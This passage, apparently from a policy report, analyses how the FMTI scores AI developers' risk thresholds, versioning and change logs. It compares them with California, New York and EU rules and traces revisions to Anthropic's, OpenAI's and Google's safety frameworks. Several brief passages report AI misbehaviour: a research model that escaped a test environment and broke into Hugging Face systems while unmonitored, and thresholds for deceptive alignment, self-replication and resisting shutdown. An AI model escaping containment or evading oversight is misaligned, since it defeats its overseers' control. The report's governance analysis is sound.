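The FMTI team could use something between one yes-or-no question and an expert's opinion by splitting its threshold item into three binary points, for the harms, the scoring and the trigger. On a strict reading, xAI's framework would then earn two of the three, and a company that disclosed nothing would earn none. This would give credit for partial disclosure without asking scorers to judge quality. However, Anthropic's detailed thresholds and Amazon's single paragraphs would both earn all three points, and separating them would still require someone to decide how much detail is enough.

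### Catalogues that award no points

Another way to avoid disputes over scoring is to set out what developers disclose and let readers judge it.

The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, catalogues AI agents, which are products that can carry out tasks for a user. Its entries describe the agents without scoring them. The fields in its *Gemini* entry, on Google's chatbot, include the product's price, its safety evaluations and how a user can stop it. Where the compilers looked for information and found none, they wrote "None found".

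This phrase means different things in different fields. It suggests that Google has not disclosed something a customer might want to know when it appears under "Sandboxing and containment approaches", but it sounds like good news under known incidents. If the compilers used a points system, they would have to decide whether each gap counts against the company.

The entry lists Google's thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, under the evaluation results rather than in the safety framework field, where a reader would expect them. That field lists Google's guidelines for the Gemini app and its general AI principles. In the evaluation results, the compilers report Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the levels tested. Someone who checked only the safety framework field might conclude that Google had no such thresholds.

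Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents the documents that developers release with their models as a set of trading cards. The first edition covers 28 models from nine companies, up to September 2026, and is meant to help readers compare the safety evidence and find gaps in the reporting. The large "CAP 99" at the top of the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rates the model's capability, not the developer's transparency, so a developer could have a high number on its card and a poor safety report.

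### Who covers versions and change logs

| Scheme | Credit for a versioning protocol or model change log? | Closest item |
|---|---|---|
| FMTI | Yes, one point for each | – |
| AI Safety Index | No | Version histories of system prompts |
| SaferAI's assessment | No | Comments on changes to safety frameworks |
| Alaga and colleagues' rubric | No | Regular review and updating of the safety framework |
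| AI Agent Index | No points for anything | Release dates and archived copies of sources |
| Free Systems | No points for disclosure | Cards for successive models |

The graded schemes probably leave out versioning and change logs because they focus on catastrophic risks, while versioning looks like a matter of customer service. But versioning also bears on those risks, because a safety test applies only to the version tested.

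The AI Safety Index comes closest to covering model updates. One of its indicators covers system prompts, a chatbot's standing instructions, and includes whether a company publishes earlier versions of them. Such a history would record edits that the FMTI's change log item leaves out. But this is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, so Anthropic's B+ in that domain does not show how good its record of past prompts is.

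The AI Agent Index links to an archived copy of most of the pages it cites, so readers can still check an entry after the company has rewritten the original. Free Systems' collection includes nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026, which lets readers compare one generation with the next even if the developer's change log has little detail. Neither source would reveal a small update to a model that kept its name.

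SaferAI, like Alaga and colleagues, focuses on updates to the safety framework. Alaga and colleagues want companies to review their frameworks continually and state in advance when they will update them. Stelling and colleagues want a change log for the framework that gives reasons for each change. For example, one version of Google's framework described a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as a dangerous acceleration in AI research. The next version compared progress only with "historical rates". Without an explanation, an outsider cannot tell whether Google had learned that the figure was wrong or wanted more leeway. A log that explained the change would not earn Google a point in the FMTI, because its change log indicator covers only the model.

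## What do disclosure laws ask for that the index does not?

The largest developers are now required by law to explain changes to their safety frameworks, but they get no points for this in the FMTI. California requires them to publish a materially changed framework, with the reason for the change, within 30 days. New York will require the same from January 2027. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have committed to keeping a change log for their frameworks, although they may only have to show it to a regulator.

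The index goes further than the three laws on versioning. None of the laws requires a developer to publish rules for naming versions of a model or to say how much notice customers will get before it retires one.

### Where the three sets of rules stand

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

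New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

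The EU's Code is voluntary. The European Commission presents it as one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, roughly what the index calls foundation models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. In a statement published with the chapter, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Their examples of models with systemic risk are OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from companies in the 2025 index.

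*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the AI Act's duties for these companies began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives new dates of December 2027 and August 2028 for the rules on high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. It also cites a report that found that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, is likely to have too few staff.

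The American laws are less secure because Congress could override them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. California's lawmakers are meanwhile trying to go further with new bills, including one from the attorney general and a state senator to slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

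### What a developer has to say about thresholds

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

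- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

California also requires the developer to describe the safeguards it applies in response to its assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The thresholds California asks developers to describe are capability thresholds, which the index's scorers also accept. California does not say where a developer should set them or require any numbers.

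The wording of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter because it requires a developer to describe its thresholds "in detail". It does not define how much detail is enough, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act.

The EU Code requires the most. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, based on a model's capabilities, for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At least one tier for each danger must be beyond what the model can do, so that the company has decided in advance what it will do about a more capable one. Signatories must also:

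- justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and other uncertainties
- outline the safeguards that each tier requires
- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached

If the risk is unacceptable, a signatory must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, although it may do so in words, such as "moderate". A developer can earn the FMTI point without publishing a justification, a safety margin or a forecast.

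However, all three sets of rules cover a narrower subject than the index. IBM earned the index's point with a minimum score on a test for insults and privacy leaks, but that score would not count as a threshold for catastrophic risk. The American definition also leaves out some alarming events. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

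### Who gets to read it

In California and New York, a large frontier developer must publish its framework on its website. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large frontier developers send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

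In the EU, most of the documentation goes to the AI Office and is not made public. The Office receives each signatory's full framework and a Model Report, which explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. The company has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a framework summary if all its models count as about as safe as, or safer than, a model that already meets the Code's conditions for comparison.

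The Code's Transparency chapter, which covers more ordinary documentation, works similarly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories provide this documentation on request to the AI Office and to businesses that build on the model. The Code only recommends that they publish it. Those businesses might therefore learn things about the model that an FMTI scorer could not.

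This difference is slightly surprising because Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped to draft the Code's Transparency chapter. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on tiers and frameworks, had different authors. Wan and colleagues report that the AI Act's transparency requirements, which predate the Code, drew on the index's 2023 edition.

They also found that companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher in the 2025 index than those that did not, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Signing probably did not cause the difference. Companies began writing their FMTI reports in spring 2025, before the Commission published the final Code that July, and the companies most willing to sign may already have been more open.

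### When a framework changes

Suppose a developer subject to all three sets of rules approves a weaker threshold on Monday 1 March 2027. It had promised to delay any model that could guide a novice through making a bioweapon, and now it will delay only a model that could do so reliably.

| Deadline | Who receives the new framework | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | The EU AI Office | A change log saying how and why it changed, with a date and version number |
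| 31 March | The public, under the laws of California and New York | A justification for the change |

The EU deadline is five business days after the company confirms the update. It applies to every update, while the American deadline applies only to a "material modification". A developer could therefore argue that the American rule does not require a public explanation for a small change in wording. It would be hard to argue this about adding "reliably" to a bioweapons threshold.

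Under the 30-day limit, the developer could release a model on 15 March that its old threshold would have delayed, and the public might not learn why the threshold had changed until the end of the month. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments on the day of release, so a careful reader might notice the change earlier.

The FMTI team would have no reason to change the developer's score for thresholds, because in both versions the developer names a harm, explains what it looks for and says what would delay a release. The legal duty is more useful than the FMTI point to someone who wants to know whether a company is weakening its promises.

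California, New York and the EU Code also require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Under the EU Code, the review must record any cases where the company failed to follow its own framework. That record would be valuable to outsiders, but the Code does not require the company to publish it in full.

### When a model changes

The American laws require a covered developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. This report is much shorter than the FMTI report of the same name. It must give the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside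 evaluators. A developer can put all this in a system card.

None of this has to include a comparison with the previous version. A reader who compared two reports could see that the newer model supports more languages, but might not learn that it had become worse at mathematics.

The developer also decides what counts as a substantial modification. Its framework must describe how it makes that decision, which is the closest either state comes to requiring a versioning protocol. For example, a published rule might require a new report whenever further training raises a model's score on a dangerous-capability test by 10 points. Customers would then know when to expect new safety information, but not whether an alias might move to another version or how long an old snapshot will stay available.

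In the EU, a company that has signed the Code must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training and giving the model new tools. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

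Every updated Model Report includes a change log with a version number and date. The log lists changes to the report, so it is closer to Anthropic's dated corrections to a system card than to a model change log. The report itself describes the versions of the model on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ, which would also be useful in a public change log.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good test of these duties. If a company subject to all three sets of rules released a similar update today, it would publish a new report in the United States only if it considered the model substantially modified, and OpenAI had expected its changes to be subtle. Even then, the required risk summaries would cover only catastrophic risks, which do not include ordinary flattery. The AI Office might receive an updated report if the company thought the change undermined its safety case,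 but users might never see it, and an honest entry in an ordinary change log would serve them better.

### The duties beside the three items

| FMTI item | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Public description of how the developer defines and assesses capability thresholds | The same, "in detail" | Measurable tiers with a justification; full text to the AI Office, public summary only if necessary |
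| Versioning and deprecation | No protocol; the framework explains when a changed model needs a new report | The same | No public protocol; the Model Report describes the versions on the market |
| Change log for the model | No running log; a public report for each new or substantially modified model | The same | No public log; updated Model Reports to the AI Office |
| No item: changes to the framework | Public justification within 30 days | The same | Change log to the AI Office within five business days |

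A developer can therefore comply with the law and miss a point on the index, or earn a point with a disclosure that would not satisfy the law. The examples below assume that the rules apply to the developer, and the scores come from applying the FMTI's notes.

| Disclosure | Legal position | FMTI score |
|---|---|---|
| A framework with capability thresholds and safeguards, but nothing that would block, delay or change a release | Possibly enough in California if it describes how the company reviews its assessments before deployment | 0 for thresholds |
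| A complete framework that only the AI Office can read | Enough for the Code when no public summary is necessary | 0 for thresholds |
| A public framework with the threshold levels redacted for public safety | Lawful in California if the redaction is necessary and the company explains it | Probably 0 for thresholds |
| A transparency report for every new model, but no policy on retirement | Lawful under all three | 0 for versioning |
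| IBM's minimum score for harmful output | Does not address catastrophic risk | 1 for thresholds |
| "We use no explicit risk thresholds." | Breaks the Code's commitments; probably inadequate in California and New York | 1 for thresholds |
| xAI's note that live search is available | Lacks the contents of a transparency report | 1 for the change log |

A developer might have a good reason to redact from its framework the exact test score at which its model becomes dangerous, since someone could use the figure to judge which models are worth stealing. California law allows this but requires the developer to explain the redaction. The FMTI's notes on thresholds include no such exception, although its notes on payments for licensed data include one for contracts that forbid disclosure. The developer might still earn the point if it described the threshold clearly in words and redacted only the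 number.

A promise of six months' notice before retiring a model can also conflict with the EU Code, which may require a signatory to withdraw the model sooner if its risks become unacceptable. A safety exception like the one in OpenAI's terms on Bedrock would allow this earlier withdrawal.

### One framework for several sets of rules

A developer can write a single document for California and the EU. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, shows what one might contain. METR wrote it from the perspective of an imaginary developer and marked which passages derive from the EU rules, from California's SB 53 or from neither. The table lists parts of the template beside the duties they match.

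| Part of the template | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Requires measurable tiers | Requires a description of thresholds |
| Estimated timelines to higher tiers | Required | Not required |
| Use of national and international standards | Not a required part of the framework | Requires a description of the developer's approach |
| Reports on risks from internal use | No separate report | Requires regular summaries to the state |
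| Change log for the framework | Required for every update | Requires a published justification for material changes |

METR's August 2025 version, from before California enacted SB 53, had no separate sections on internal-use reports or a change log. The November version has both. SB 53 explains the section on internal-use reports, but the Code had required a framework change log since it was published in July. A developer can satisfy both sets of rules by keeping one public log with a version number, a date and a reason for each change, and sending it to the AI Office within the shorter deadline.

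The August version also has an example threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the model's weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it to customers, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities.

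This passage would earn the FMTI point, because it names a harm, explains the measurement and changes how the company releases the model. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe this tier or its safeguards, and that the safeguards may not be enough. A company that copied the passage would still have to write tiers for the other dangers and explain to the AI Office why checking customers' identities makes the risk acceptable.

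### What happens after a breach

A developer that publishes a threshold and then ignores it keeps its FMTI point, because the scorers assess what it disclosed. In California, a large frontier developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

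New York has the same limit for a first violation and a limit of $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers there must also file a statement with the state that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The state can fine them $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

The EU's fines can be much larger. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. These fines are for breaking the AI Act, not the voluntary Code, but a signatory that ignores the Code loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

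Regulators can enforce these laws only if someone discovers violations. Outsiders can easily see that a framework is missing, but they usually can't tell whether a company skipped a test it had promised to run. California therefore protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and it requires large frontier developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

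The penalties also give companies a reason to make weaker commitments, since "we may consider a delay" is much harder to break than "we will delay the release." California's law requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum for how firm their commitments must be. The FMTI's requirement for an explicit trigger and New York's requirement for detail both slightly encourage firmer commitments.

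A company's FMTI report could become evidence in California. The state's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so it would appear to cover a false description of a threshold, even one written only to earn a point on the index. A company that made the statement reasonably and in good faith would have a defence.

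## What happens to a score when the model or the thresholds change?

An index score describes one model at one time. In the 19 months after the FMTI team chose its flagships in May 2025, several developers released new models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed their thresholds or the rules around them.

### Scored models and newer ones

| Developer | Scored model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
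| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025; Claude Opus 4.6, by February 2026; newer ones since |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Further versions in August 2025 and April 2026 |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Granite 4.0, already in preview when IBM wrote its report |

Disclosures about thresholds mostly still apply when a new model is released, because a safety framework usually covers all of a company's most capable models. IBM likewise applies its minimum safety score to any release. Test results apply only to the model tested. OpenAI told the FMTI team that o3 was below the High threshold in every category, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has reached Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity.

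A versioning protocol carries over to a new model if the developer wrote it for all its models, as Anthropic did with its promise of six months' notice. Amazon gave different answers about Titan and Nova, so it is worth checking whether a protocol does carry over. Change logs carry over least. The page usually stays in place, but a customer can't learn from DeepSeek's detailed entry on R1-0528 how a later model has changed.

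Scores for whole companies also go out of date. Wan and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2025 Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025 and OpenAI fell from second to fifth, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. The new indicators explain part of these changes, but a buyer in 2025 still could not have relied on the 2023 ranking.

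### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and links to the earlier versions. It also provides redlines, which are copies with the changes marked, for several of these versions.

| Version | Main change | Effect | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First version | – | – |
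| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Loosened | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Added | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 protections |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop certain insiders | Loosened | A "minor revision" |
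| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with safety roadmaps and risk reports; no commitment to pause unilaterally | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | To keep what worked and fix shortcomings |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold | Clarified | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | More outside review and oversight by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No threshold changed | – |
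| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Revised | To track the danger better |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

Version 2.0's longer testing interval may well produce better tests, but Anthropic adopted it just after finishing its latest tests three days past the old three-month deadline. Anthropic admitted this when it released version 2.0. It also admitted that in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the old policy mentioned. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

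Version 2.2, which was in force when the FMTI team chose its models, kept the thresholds but changed the security required once a model reaches one. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves its ASL-3 security has to stop. Version 2.2 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard.

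Anthropic rewrote its policy in version 3.0 as one of the old thresholds was becoming hard to apply. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic attributed the changes to what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years.

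The higher AI research threshold now also differs from the one in Anthropic's FMTI report, which describes a doubling in the growth of effective computing power. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that the threshold concerns a doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, in each of four categories. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels in each of three categories. It raised some thresholds and lowered others.

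| Threshold | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and Medium | Defined for every category | None | Removed |
| Persuasion | Four levels | None | Removed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the same category as chemical and biological ones | A subject for research, without High or Critical levels | Removed |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Included helping anyone to make a known weapon | A highly dangerous new threat, or automation of the whole process | Loosened |
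| Cybersecurity, Critical | Exploits for new flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightened |
| AI research, Critical | Fully autonomous AI research | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Loosened |

A threshold is looser here if a model has to do more to reach it. The 2023 version also treated a model as Critical if it could survive and copy itself without much human help, or escape OpenAI's security. OpenAI made self-replication a research subject because it thought it did not yet understand the danger well enough to set a formal threshold.

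OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in how it ran the framework. It now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning, because persuasion did not fit the criteria and many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI also argued that nobody could fully study the risk from nuclear weapons without classified information.

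In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the argument on persuasion unconvincing, because OpenAI must still do its part even if society also needs to respond. He also thought the lower levels had been useful for comparing models, even if every new model would reach Medium. He has a fair point about disclosure, since a reader could once see a model move from Low to Medium but now sees only that it is below High.

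The tighter cybersecurity threshold affected a real decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". This closely matches the 2025 wording but might not have met the 2023 wording, which required a model to do this across all software projects. Under both versions, a model can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

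### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that would go beyond the existing framework.

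*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. However, OpenAI's 1 September announcement confirming that Astra had reached Critical still linked to the April 2025 page on the framework. OpenAI released Astra two days later. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

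Many of OpenAI's changes concern unreleased models. In July, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

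OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if there is not enough evidence of safety. It trains its frontier models without internet access and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

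The document is organised by stage, not by High and Critical levels, so it supplements those thresholds. It would add little to OpenAI's FMTI score because the index's notes on thresholds concern releases, and a rule that stops a dangerous training run earns no extra credit.

Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a second framework, which it wrote to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. A scorer would need to record which framework justified awarding the point.

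### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published four versions of its framework.

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | First version |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals | Added |
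| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation; sharper definitions of the critical levels | Added and revised |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Levels in some areas; a higher security standard; misalignment and AI research merged | Added, tightened and reorganised |

The policy database AGORA summarises the first two versions in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Version 1.0 had separate levels for autonomy, but Google's 2025 FMTI report does not include autonomy among its categories.

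Google added a threshold in version 3.0 for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. OpenAI had removed its persuasion thresholds five months earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards.

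This revision came out after Google had written its FMTI report but before the index published it, so the report's list of harms was already out of date when the scores appeared.

Google described version 3.1 in a note added to its September 2025 announcement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, points out that this was the only version without a press release. It describes the revision as an improvement overall, especially the new levels and the security standard, but criticises the new governance section as thin and notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement.

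### Moving a threshold without losing the point

OpenAI's 2025 revision shows that moving a threshold has little effect on the index score. The scores below come from applying the 2025 notes to both versions, although the FMTI team scored only the second.

| Requirement | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes | Four categories, including persuasion | Three categories, without persuasion |
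| Method of scoring | Tests before and after safeguards, on four levels | Automated tests, with closer study if necessary, against two levels |
| Effect on release | No release above Medium after safeguards | No release at High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| FMTI score | 1 | 1 |

Suppose OpenAI builds a model whose writing is as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", which was the 2023 definition of High for persuasion. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not release the model until safeguards lowered the score to Medium. The 2025 rules have no persuasion threshold that would block the release, although OpenAI's other policies still restrict political uses.

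OpenAI keeps its point because its three remaining categories satisfy the notes. It would also have kept the point if it had made every threshold stricter. Both scores are 1, so a reader comparing them could not tell that OpenAI had removed one risk category from the framework and lowered the threshold for Critical in another.

### Should a revision history earn a point?

An index could use a separate indicator to give developers credit for showing how their thresholds have changed. To earn that credit, a developer might have to publish every version with its date, mark what changed, say whether the change makes the rules stricter or looser, and give a reason. Some developers are legally required to explain material changes, but an index could apply the same standard to every developer.

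The case for such a point rests on what thresholds are for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, describes one aim as forcing developers to work urgently on safeguards. If a company has said it cannot safely train a model with a certain ability until certain protections are ready, it has a strong reason to finish them. That pressure disappears if the company can quietly move the threshold as its models approach it.

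Outsiders currently have to find such changes themselves. Anthropic makes this easiest. However, its log includes the purpose of the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 but not whether the threshold is now higher or lower, so readers have to open the redline to find out. Google DeepMind lists all its versions with their dates. OpenAI included a change log in version 2, but readers have to piece together its 2026 changes from several announcements.

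The main objection to deducting points for a revised threshold is that the revision may reflect better knowledge. OpenAI called its first thresholds "speculative" and said it would refine them as research advanced. Anthropic clarified its AI research threshold because readers had pointed out that it could mean two different things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates as a feature that such policies share. An index that deducted points for every revision would favour a company that published a poor threshold and never revised it.

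Loosening a commitment can be defensible too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. It also warns that other companies might use Anthropic's rewrite to excuse weakening their own commitments without adding anything in return.

These objections apply to rewarding stability, but not to rewarding a clear record. Under the proposed indicator, a company could loosen a threshold and still earn the point if it said so plainly. Scorers would not have to decide whether the reason was good, and "our understanding has improved" is easy to write, so the point would not show that the change was justified. Readers would at least have the old and new wording side by side.

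### Would continuous tracking help?

The FMTI team could update scores whenever a developer releases a flagship model or revises a policy, but this would take a lot of time. Wan and colleagues say the 2025 edition took the team a year.

Tracking only the three items would take much less time. They account for 3 × 13 = 39 of the 1,300 entries, or 3%. If the work were spread evenly, scoring them once would take about 11 days of the team's year, and scoring them every quarter would take about 44. These estimates are rough. They could be too high because the year included redesigning the indicators, which a quarterly check would not need, or too low because contacting 13 companies takes time even when there are few questions.

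Software could do some of the searching, as an AI agent did in 2025, but people would still have to check what it found. Simple page monitoring needs checking too. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to web pages, reported in August that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework, but the only change was that the page linked to a different featured article, on another subject.

Monitoring can also miss real changes. A tool that tracked only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would have missed the new training rules, because OpenAI announced them on other pages. Tracking Google's list of versions, however, would have revealed version 3.1 even without a press release.

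Faster scoring would also give companies less time to reply to their draft scores, and those replies raised the totals considerably in 2025. A tracker that skipped this step would miss information that companies publish only when the team asks for it, so its scores would not be comparable with those in the annual edition.

As a compromise, the index team could continue to run the full index occasionally and recheck individual items after a major change. It could print the date of the last check and the policy version beside each point, and keep the old score visible. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic published five new versions of its framework and Google published two, so the team would have done seven rechecks for those companies in 14 months.

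Most of the seven would probably have led to another score of 1. Anthropic's version 3.0 would have needed the closest reading, because the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and the notes require a trigger for action. For the others, a recheck would have confirmed that thresholds were still public but not shown whether they had become stricter or looser. The team would need both the revision-history indicator and the more frequent checks to capture that.

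## Would another scorer give the same points?

Another member of the index team would usually give the same points. Wan and colleagues report that in the 2025 edition, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 entries. But both scorers read the same report on each developer. Who wrote that report and whether the developer replied to its draft scores can affect the score more than the choice of scorer does.

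### How much of the agreement is luck?

Two scorers who each awarded points at random to 40.7% of entries, the final mean, would still agree on about 52% of entries. They would both award the point 17% of the time (0.407 × 0.407) and both withhold it 35% of the time (0.593 × 0.593).

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

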